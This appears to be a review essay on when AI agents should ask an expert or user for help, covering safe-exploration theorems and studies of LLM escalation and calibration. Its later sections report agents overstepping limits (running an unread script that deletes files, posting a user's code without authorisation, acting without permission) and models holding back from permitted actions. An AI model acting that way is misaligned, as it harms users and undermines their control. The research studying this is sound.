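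Guarantees for learning algorithms usually limit regret, defined here as the reward lost relative to the best policy. An algorithm succeeds if its average regret per step shrinks to zero over time. An agent can try every action many times and still meet this standard, provided it loses a limited amount of reward on each bad trial. An agent that enters a trap loses the reward of every later step, so most theorems assume there are no traps or that the environment resets after each episode. Others compare the agent only with what it could still earn from its present state, so an agent in a trap adds no further regret. Kosoy points out that algorithms that meet such standards in general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

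Small risks also add up over many steps. An agent with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at each step has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 1,000 steps safely. To raise that to 99%, it would need a risk of about 0.001% per step. If the risk is 1/T at each of T steps, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe stays near 37% as T grows, so the risk per step has to fall faster than 1/T for that chance to approach 100%. A risk of 1/√T per step also shrinks to zero, but too slowly. Over 10,000 steps, it is 1% per step, which leaves practically no chance of avoiding catastrophe.

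### A model with a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make the chance of avoiding catastrophe the agent's objective. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks the expert, whom they call the mentor. If it asks, it learns the expert's action for that input, and that action takes effect. The payoff μ_t(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. The agent's overall chance is therefore the product of its payoffs. Writing π_E for the expert's policy and y_t for the action that takes effect, the regret is

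R_T = Π μ_t(x_t, π_E(x_t)) − Π μ_t(x_t, y_t),

where both products run over all T rounds. The agent should bring both its expected regret and its query rate towards zero as T grows. This is much stricter than the usual standard, because the total regret has to vanish and not just the average.

The agent never observes the payoffs. In reality, one sees whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, so the agent learns only by asking. To use an answer elsewhere, it relies on an assumption called local generalisation:

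|μ_t(x, π_E(x)) − μ_t(x, π_E(x′))| ≤ ρ‖x − x′‖.

If the agent faces x and copies the expert's action for x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the expert's by at most ρ times the distance between the two inputs.

### Why occasional questions can fail

Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's query rate goes to zero, its worst-case expected regret goes to 1. This means that on some problems the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the expert is certain to avoid. The result holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows ρ and every input in advance.

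The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into f equal sections, and a coin toss in each section decides which of two actions is safe. The other action has no risk at the edges of the section and a risk of ρ/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. An answer in one section reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has to guess in any section where it has not asked.

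With one section per step, each wrong guess carries so little risk that the agent avoids catastrophe with probability at least about e^(−ρ/2), or 61% if ρ = 1. With as few sections as questions, the agent could ask in every one. The proof therefore uses a number in between. Suppose ρ = 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, with 31,623 sections. The agent asks no questions in at least 97% of the sections. It guesses wrong half the time there, with an average risk of about 0.0008% per wrong guess, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%. With 10,000 questions in 100 million steps and a million sections, the chance is about four in a million.

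### When the expert's policy is learnable

That construction relies on an expert whose policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming the policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. One measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which its policies can produce every possible pattern of two actions. A class of rules with a single cut-off has dimension 1, while the class in the negative result has dimension f, which grows without limit.

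If the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be "smooth", meaning that no region gets more than 1/σ times the probability it would have under a uniform distribution. If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement. If that dimension is d, some learner makes at most d mistakes when it is told the right action after every step. Even the class of cut-off rules has an infinite Littlestone dimension.

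The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At each step, the agent draws a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and uses it to pick a proposed action. With a small fixed probability, the agent asks the expert what to do and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer. It also asks the expert when the expert has never given the proposed action as an answer for a similar input. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

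Suppose an agent drives a vehicle across flooded fords. The input is the depth of the water, and the actions are to cross or turn back. The expert safely crosses water up to 47 cm deep, but the agent doesn't know this limit. It has asked twice so far, and the expert crossed at 20 cm and turned back at 80 cm. The agent treats depths within 5 cm of each other as similar, and ρ is 0.02% per centimetre. The table leaves out the random questions.

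| Depth | Proposed action | Nearest answer with that action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 cm | cross | 20 cm | the agent crosses |
| 45 cm | cross | 20 cm | it asks, and the expert crosses |
| 48 cm | cross | 45 cm | the agent crosses, wrongly |
| 48 cm | turn back | 80 cm | it asks, and the expert turns back |

In the last row, the agent has an answer for 45 cm but still asks, because that answer was to cross. The mistake in the previous row adds a risk of at most 3 × 0.02%, or 0.06%, but if the agent repeated it 1,000 times, its chance of avoiding catastrophe could fall to 55%. The algorithm therefore needs random questions to limit the number of mistakes, and questions about unfamiliar inputs to limit the risk from each one.

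For inputs with n dimensions and two actions, the bounds are

expected regret = O((dρ/σ) T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T),

expected questions = O(T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) [(d/σ) log T + Dⁿ]).

Here d is the dimension of the policy class, D is the largest distance between two inputs, and O(·) means at most a constant times the expression inside it. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, σ does not appear. The agent must know the policy class but not ρ. To handle more than two actions, it learns a separate yes-or-no rule for each action.

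The guarantee limits the agent's risk only relative to the expert's. If the expert has a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at each of 1,000 steps, both the expert and an agent with no regret have only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no expert is almost always safe. They also show that some assumption like local generalisation is necessary. If any departure from the expert's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which is impossible to guarantee even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

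### Tasks in which actions have lasting effects

The 2024 model compares the agent and the expert on the same inputs, so an agent that gets itself into a bad situation is judged only on what it does there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to MDPs with infinitely many states, no resets and possible traps. The agent and the expert start in the same state and continue separately, and regret is the difference in their expected total reward. If the agent falls into a trap that the expert avoids, the regret includes all the reward the agent misses as a result.

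Their proof treats a harmful change in the next state as the catastrophe. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so one such change can lose the agent at most 1 at every later step. If the algorithm's total regret for avoiding catastrophe is at most R, its regret in the MDP is at most (T + 1)R. With T = 10,000 and R = 0.01, this is about 100 in total, or 0.01 per step. Since R itself shrinks as T grows, the average regret goes to zero. The final bounds are

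expected regret = O(ρT^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) (d log T + 1/σ)),

expected questions = O(T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ])).

The expert must follow a fixed policy from a known learnable class, but the policy need not be optimal. Local generalisation now applies to transitions. If the agent takes the expert's action for one state in a different state, the distribution of the next state changes by at most ρ times the distance between the two states. The smooth version of the theorem also requires the next state to be spread over enough possibilities, which rules out many predictable environments.

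How useful these bounds are depends largely on the number of dimensions. In the version of the algorithm behind them, the agent asks at random in a share T^(−1/(2n+2)) of familiar states, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions. For a task of 10,000 steps, this is 10% with one dimension and about 66% with ten. The share would fall to 1% only in a task of 10⁸ steps with one dimension, or 10⁴⁴ with ten. These rates are sufficient for the proof, but a better algorithm might ask less often. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that starting with a set of recorded decisions could considerably reduce the number of questions.

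### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which is true, so it needs no measure of similarity. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the expert's policy, and the numbers of states and actions are finite. The expert must be "ε-sane", which means that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than ε.

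The agent samples a hypothesis with probability proportional to its current belief in it, then follows a policy optimal for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the expert might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action must be safe, so the agent takes it. Otherwise it defers. It also drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a limit.

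In the example with actions a and b, the agent has two hypotheses and can't be sure that either action is safe, so it defers to the expert. The expert takes a, which it would never do if a led to the trap. After this one question, the agent rejects the hypothesis that a leads to the trap and takes a from then on.

Kosoy scales regret to lie between 0 and 1 and proves that, when the discount factor γ is close enough to 1,

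regret < CΞ(1 − γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = [N⁶ ln N (1/ε + m)(b + 1)]^(1/4).

Here C is a constant, m is the number of actions, and b measures how costly recoverable mistakes can be. The probability of more than K deferrals over the agent's whole infinite run is at most

C{Ξ(1 − γ)^(1/4) + (1/K)[N⁶(ln N)³(1/ε + m)³/(1 − γ)]^(1/4)}.

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. If it rises from 10⁴ to 10⁸, the typical number of deferrals the bound allows rises only tenfold. The bound grows faster with the number of hypotheses, increasing more than a thousandfold when there are a hundred times as many hypotheses.

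Regret here is measured against the optimal policy, so the agent can do much better than its expert. An expert who picks at random among safe actions is ε-sane for a small enough ε, and the agent will still learn which of them is best. But the requirement that the expert never enters a trap allows no exceptions. Suppose b leads to the trap only half the time, and the expert takes b once by mistake without being trapped. The agent will reject the true hypothesis, conclude that a is the dangerous action, and take b until it is trapped.

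### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the assumption of a finite environment. Their agent starts with a probability for each model in a countable set, and the models can depend on the entire history. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds β, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. That value is the robust value from earlier sections, except that the ambiguity set changes as evidence comes in.

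Suppose an agent can open a valve that nobody has opened before. Opening it is worth 0.8 under a model with probability 0.90, but ends all future reward under a second model with probability 0.07. Leaving it closed is worth 0.4 under both. With β = 0.95, the agent considers both models and leaves the valve closed. With β = 0.85, it considers only the first model and opens the valve.

To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one model of the environment and one model of the expert from its current beliefs and calculates what the expert would earn under them. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is 0. For example, suppose the expert would earn 0.7, the agent's worst-case value is 0.4, and the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent then defers if the margin is below 0.3, which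 has probability 0.15.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the expert's policy are among the agent's models and that the rewards the agent receives never fall below some positive minimum. They then prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy is at least as valuable as the expert's in the limit, and the probability of deferring goes to 0.

Their safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened and that is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. With probability at least

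1 − (1 − β)/w,

the agent never causes the event for the first time, although the expert might. Here w is the initial probability of a model that matches the true environment until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, the evidence cannot separate this model from the truth. If β is high enough, the agent therefore always considers it and sees no value in causing the event. Nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad. If the expert opens the valve and rewards continue, the pessimistic model is refuted and the agent may open the valve itself.

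The required β can be very close to 1. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.99999999, so the agent has to account for very improbable models. Having the expert make the decisions at first can help by raising the probability of the true model and its pessimistic counterpart. Even so, the theorems give no limit on the number of deferrals, and the calculation is intractable except for very simple classes of models.

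| Design | Performance guarantee | Deferrals | Main demand on the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, separate rounds | close to the expert's chance of avoiding catastrophe | rate goes to 0 at a known speed | a fixed policy from a learnable class |
| Plaut and colleagues, MDPs | close to the expert's average reward | rate goes to 0 at a known speed | a fixed policy from a learnable class |
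| Kosoy | close to the optimal reward | number limited with high probability | never enters a trap |
| Cohen and Hutter | at least the expert's value in the limit | probability goes to 0 at an unknown speed | a policy among the agent's models |

### What the agent learns by asking

In both models by Plaut and colleagues, the agent learns only from the expert's answers. Even a thousand successful actions of its own do not change the weight of any candidate policy. Ignoring these successes is reasonable when the risk is small, since an agent would usually survive a 0.1% risk many times before anything went wrong. But the agent also cannot discover an action better than the expert's.

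The random questions are necessary because an agent that asked only in unfamiliar situations could keep making the same mistake in familiar ones. In the 2025 algorithm, when the agent asks a random question about a familiar state, it learns from the answer but does not defer to it, and still carries out its own proposed action. In practice, an agent that already has the answer should usually follow it.

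Kosoy's agent and the pessimistic agent also learn from what happens after their own actions. Deferrals add evidence about the expert's policy and, in Kosoy's design, about which actions are safe. Cohen and Hutter describe an expert who tosses a fair coin at every step, although heads earns 1 and tails only 0.5. Their agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however high β is. At the other extreme, the expert in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* knows both the environment and the reward, and the agent knows neither.

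Asking an expert what to do can also help an agent avoid dangers that the expert would miss as a supervisor. Cohen and Hutter note that a person may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves. An agent that waits for the expert to object may therefore not benefit from the expert's caution.

### How far the assumptions hold

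Local generalisation depends on how the agent represents its situation. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which usually mean a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a representation based on size alone would treat two very different cases as nearly the same. The agent needs to know the exact distance to the nearest relevant question, though not the whole representation. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built.

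The state must also include everything the expert relies on. If it omits a patient's frailty, for example, asking more questions won't remove the error, because patients with the same recorded state would need different answers.

None of the theorems assigns a penalty to asking. By the earlier rule, a deferral is immediately worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than c/L. A worst-case agent that knew ρ would therefore ask whenever its nearest matching answer was more than c/(ρL) away. In the ford example, with c = 1 and L = 10,000, this distance is 0.5 cm, a tenth of the distance the agent used. The calculation omits an answer's value for later decisions, which would justify asking at even shorter distances early in a long task.

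The theorems also assume that the expert answers before the agent has to act. An agent driving a car may recognise an unfamiliar situation too late for a reply to help.

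## How well do AI agents decide when to escalate?

To follow the rule for a single decision, an agent has to estimate its chance of being right, compare that estimate with the threshold implied by the costs, and act on the result. It can therefore escalate badly because its estimate is poor, because its threshold doesn't match the costs, or because it knows the costs but fails to use them. These problems need different remedies, and the escalation rate alone isn't enough to tell them apart. For example, improving the estimate does little for an agent that ignores costs.

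### Eight models and recorded human decisions

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested a smaller and a larger model from each of the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the recorded human decision.

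Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a sentence about how predictable such cases are, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, and then made a prediction. In the second, it chose whether to implement that prediction or escalate to a person. Because the sentence supplied an accuracy figure, the researchers could measure how each model's escalation rate varied with that figure, separately from the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

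Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but overall escalation rates differed widely between models. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's rates and took the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% as the model's implicit threshold. They had not yet told the models how bad a mistake was compared with a deferral, so no threshold below 100% was wrong in itself. But under the rule p < 1 − c/L, each threshold implies how many deferrals are as bad as one mistake. The last column gives this number.

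| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied L/c |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate most decisions even if it were certain to be right. That cannot be justified if escalating carries any penalty. The figures are approximate because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

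Model size did not predict the escalation threshold. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalated much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. An organisation that upgrades to a larger model in the same family could therefore see its escalation rate rise or fall sharply.

The topic also affected how often models escalated. In a fifth set of cases, about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, the six models tested escalated 68% to 100% of the time, and the accuracy figure made little difference.

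### The cost of a biased self-estimate

To find out what the models believed about their own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure. If a model then escalated 30% of cases, the same rate as when the stated accuracy was 88%, they would infer that it believed it was 88% accurate. This method assumes that removing the figure changes only the model's belief about its accuracy. A model that escalated more just because it had less information would look underconfident.

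Models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while average accuracy ranged only from 75% to 80%. Mixtral was the most overconfident on average, but it was also one of the two models most inclined to escalate. It needed high confidence to act without escalating, so its escalation rate did not reveal its overconfidence.

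DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove a theorem about bias. If the agent's estimate is p + μ instead of p, it defers when

p < 1 − c/L − μ,

and its expected cost rises with the size of μ in either direction. Take L = 10 and c = 1, and suppose that p is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. An agent with correct estimates has an average loss of 0.90. Overconfidence of 0.05 adds 0.025 to this, and overconfidence of 0.10 adds 0.10. Doubling a small bias quadruples the extra loss, because the agent makes more wrong choices and the worst of them are worse. With a bias of 0.40, about the largest gap the researchers found for Qwen3.5-9B, the agent never defers and its average loss is 2.50.

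Raising the threshold by μ easily corrects a constant bias once it has been measured, but no single adjustment would correct GPT-5-mini's bias, because it varied between tasks. The model's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments.

### Failing to use a known cost

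The researchers next told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which puts the threshold at 75%. They also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The table gives the share of decisions that were correct by this threshold when the prompt again included the accuracy figure.

| Model | Baseline | Cost stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
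| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

With the cost stated and no extra reasoning, Qwen had both numbers it needed but still got more than a third of the decisions wrong, so neither a poor self-estimate nor ignorance of the costs can explain the errors. When Qwen reasoned without the stated cost, its predictions improved but it escalated less, so its decisions were no better. GPT-5-mini gained 11 points from the stated cost alone, so the paper's claim that stating costs has no effect by itself holds only for Qwen. The results with extra reasoning are less precise because those runs used 50 cases per condition instead of 250.

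Fine-tuning worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of a rule: multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the product is greater than 1. At 70% accuracy and a ratio of 4, the product is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the model should escalate. The trained model made every decision correctly in 11 of 12 combinations of task and wording, and 98.3% of decisions correctly in the other. The 12 combinations included the film task, which was not in its training data.

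Without the accuracy figure, the trained model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but with an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Such a guess does little harm when a mistake counts as much as 2 or 50 deferrals, because the threshold is then 50% or 98%, far from the guess. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, and only 48% to 68% of the decisions were correct. Training had taught the model to apply a known ratio but not to estimate its own accuracy reliably.

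The 100% score therefore measures how well the model applies a rule to numbers in its prompt. In most real uses, nobody supplies an accuracy figure for each case. Each task was also a single choice between two answers, with fixed costs and a person whose answer always counted as correct.

### Predicting failure over a whole task

An agent on a longer task has to judge at each step whether the whole task will succeed. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how confident they were in the current action and how likely they were to complete the task. The tasks came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a limit of 50 steps.

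They compared these answers with a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. The table gives the probability that a step from a successful run received a higher estimate than a step from a failed run. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Estimate | Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of final success | 0.591 | 0.533 | 0.293 |
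| Product of step confidences so far | 0.630 | 0.732 | 0.662 |
| Number of steps so far | 0.562 | 0.755 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the number of steps predicted failure best, because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue towards the step limit. Llama's stated forecasts were misleading, because it tended to predict a higher chance of success in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, two thirds of Qwen's runs lasted exactly three steps, so the step count was of little use. When Lin and colleagues gave the same questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, its forecasts and the product of its step confidences both ranked runs better than the step count did, although both were much too high on average. The most useful estimate therefore depends on the task and the model.

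In all four combinations of model and task, the forecasts became too optimistic as a run went on. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. By the theorem on bias, an agent with a threshold of 0.85 and forecasts 0.42 too high would defer only if its real chance of success was below 0.43. Llama's forecasts went from 30 points too high to 83 points too high. But both models' confidence in their individual actions was too low throughout, so testing one kind of estimate is a poor guide to the other.

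Recalibrating an agent's estimates on past outcomes can correct their average level but can't make them more informative. After Lin and colleagues recalibrated Llama's forecasts, the forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated because nearly every step received the same estimate, about 11%. An agent with the same estimate at every step would defer at all of them or none.

The agents were also confident when they first went wrong. In ALFWorld runs with an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, and the average stated confidence in that action was about 0.85 for both. In roughly 60% of these runs the agent later recovered from the error, but at most one in ten succeeded, because the recovery had used up too many steps. An agent that asks for help only when its stated confidence falls will therefore often ask too late.

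### Handing uncertain actions to a larger model

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) calculates uncertainty from token probabilities instead of asking the agent how confident it is. A small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. If its uncertainty about the action exceeds a threshold, a larger model takes over for that step, reasons afresh and chooses the action.

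The researchers tried three measures of the model's uncertainty about an action. Sequence probability is the sum of −log(probability) over the action's tokens. Perplexity, as they define it, is that sum divided by the number of tokens. Mean token entropy is the average entropy of the model's predictions for those tokens. For a command of four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, sequence probability is 0.42 and perplexity is 0.11. For eight such tokens, sequence probability doubles and perplexity stays the same, so sequence probability makes long commands look more uncertain.

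To compare the measures, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps that a small model took in ALFWorld as right or wrong. The probability that a wrong step had higher uncertainty than a right one was 0.68 to 0.71 when they measured the uncertainty of the action, and 0.60 to 0.68 when they measured that of the preceding reasoning. Twelve other measures, most of which compare several sampled answers, reached at most 0.67 and needed more computation.

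The researchers ran the small model alone on 100 practice episodes and set the threshold at the value that would have called the larger model five times per episode on average, which amounts to a deferral budget. The uncertainty score only has to rank actions, so it need not be a calibrated probability, unlike the belief in Shaikh's self-escalation test. But a threshold set this way ignores what a call costs, how much a mistake matters, and whether the larger model would do better.

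The tests used 400 ALFWorld episodes and 200 episodes of MiniGrid, in which the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The table shows the results with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one.

| Policy | ALFWorld success | MiniGrid success | Cost of the ALFWorld runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | 85.5% | $9.22 |
| Random deferral | 77.0% | 93.0% | $14.15 |
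| Deferral by perplexity | 80.8% | 95.0% | $16.25 |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | 99.0% | about $45 |

On ALFWorld, deferring about 15% of the steps to the large model matched its success rate for a little over a third of its cost. On MiniGrid, using perplexity to decide when to defer closed about 70% of the gap between the small and large models.

Random deferral also achieved most of the improvement. Its success rate on ALFWorld was only 3.8 points below that of deferral by perplexity, with standard deviations of 2.6 and 1.1 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a better model choose some of the actions, regardless of which ones. Deferral by perplexity had a clearer advantage on MiniGrid, where it needed 697 calls and random deferral needed 892.

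On ALFWorld, most deferrals came late because the small model's token uncertainty grew as it went further down a bad path. This is one advantage of token uncertainty over the stated forecasts in Lin and colleagues' tests, which became too optimistic at that stage. But if first errors usually come in the first third of a run, a threshold that triggers mainly near the end will miss many of the most valuable deferrals.

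Token uncertainty is also less useful when the small model is very weak. Llama 4 Maverick did poorly on MiniGrid, and its deferrals were spread more evenly over the episode. Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest that it was too bad at the task for its uncertainty to indicate when it was likely to be wrong.

### Ambiguous instructions

So far, a wrong answer has meant one that fails the task. An agent may also need to ask because its instructions are unclear or because the decision belongs to the user. If the decision belongs to the user, the agent should ask even if it would choose equally well. The threshold rule still applies if L includes the loss from acting without permission.

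In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested how agents that operate a desktop computer handle unclear instructions. In one of 30 ambiguous tasks, the user asks the agent to run "the script" that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often picked a script by its file name and ran it without reading it, which deleted all the files.

The models were GPT-4.1, o4-mini, GPT-5, Computer-Use-Preview, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B. On average, they set out to act on an unsupported assumption in 74% of the ambiguous tasks. The rate ranged from 57% for Claude Opus 4 to 90% for DeepSeek-R1. They completed the unwanted action in 43% of the tasks. The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced such behaviour, so these rates do not measure how often agents fail in ordinary use.

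Across all 90 benchmark tasks, which also included harmful contexts and contradictory goals, a prompt to pause and reflect before each step reduced the rate from 63% to 21% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84% to 44% for GPT-4.1. But recognising a problem did not always change what the agent did. With a similar prompt, o4-mini wrote that a file permission was insecure and named a safer one, but still set the insecure one.

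### Asking before exceeding authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 286 tasks built from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In one case, the user asks for help with a compilation error and allows the agent to consult a forum, but the agent posts the user's code there from the user's account. Each task could be completed without overstepping. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused proposals to take unauthorised actions.

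Four models overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate varied with the model and the software around it, from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3. Overall, agents overstepped about as often at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). In matched tasks, they overstepped only slightly less often when doing so would cause direct harm (17.9%) than when it would not (20.8%).

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of runs where they did not. Consulting may not have caused the difference, since agents may ask more often when a task's limits are easier to see. The 14.0% is surprisingly high, given that the user refused every unauthorised proposal. Agents that consulted the user and still overstepped must have asked about something else, acted before asking, or ignored the answer.

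*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) sets a strict standard for permission. A user's "go ahead" covers what the agent has just proposed and applies only from then on. Neither silence nor the agent's own view of what the user wanted counts as permission. By this standard, an agent like Friday that asks, waits six minutes and then acts without a reply would overstep if the action was outside its existing instructions.

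*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether models ask too often as well as too rarely. Ten models read 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action, and chose either to act or to hold back by asking permission, requesting a missing fact or refusing. Three computer-science students labelled the same scenarios. The models acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where at least two students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where at least two would have acted. Because the students were few and often disagreed with each other, these differences from their judgement are not clearly errors.

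GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 55% of the cases where the students would have held back, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 40%. In its system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the model took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. An agent can take fewer such actions and still ask less often than people would like.

Some of the scenarios came in pairs meant to differ in only one feature. For example, one version involved moving a file to the trash and the other deleting it permanently, or a mistake had worse consequences in one version than in the other. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's decisions matched the students' more often than any other model's did, but worse consequences did not change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs designed to test this. A model can therefore score well by being cautious in general, even if its decisions don't depend on how bad a mistake would be.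 Some pairs accidentally differed in a second feature too, which makes the size of the effect uncertain for several models.

When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules about when to ask, their balanced accuracy was at least 97.3%. Like the fine-tuned Qwen model, they could apply a clear rule, so much of their trouble with vague instructions probably comes from having to set the threshold themselves.

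Every model also stopped to ask less often when it had to carry out a task with simulated tools than when it judged a proposed action in the same scenario. The rate at which one model asked fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. An organisation that tests a model only by asking what it would do should expect far fewer questions once the model is doing the work.
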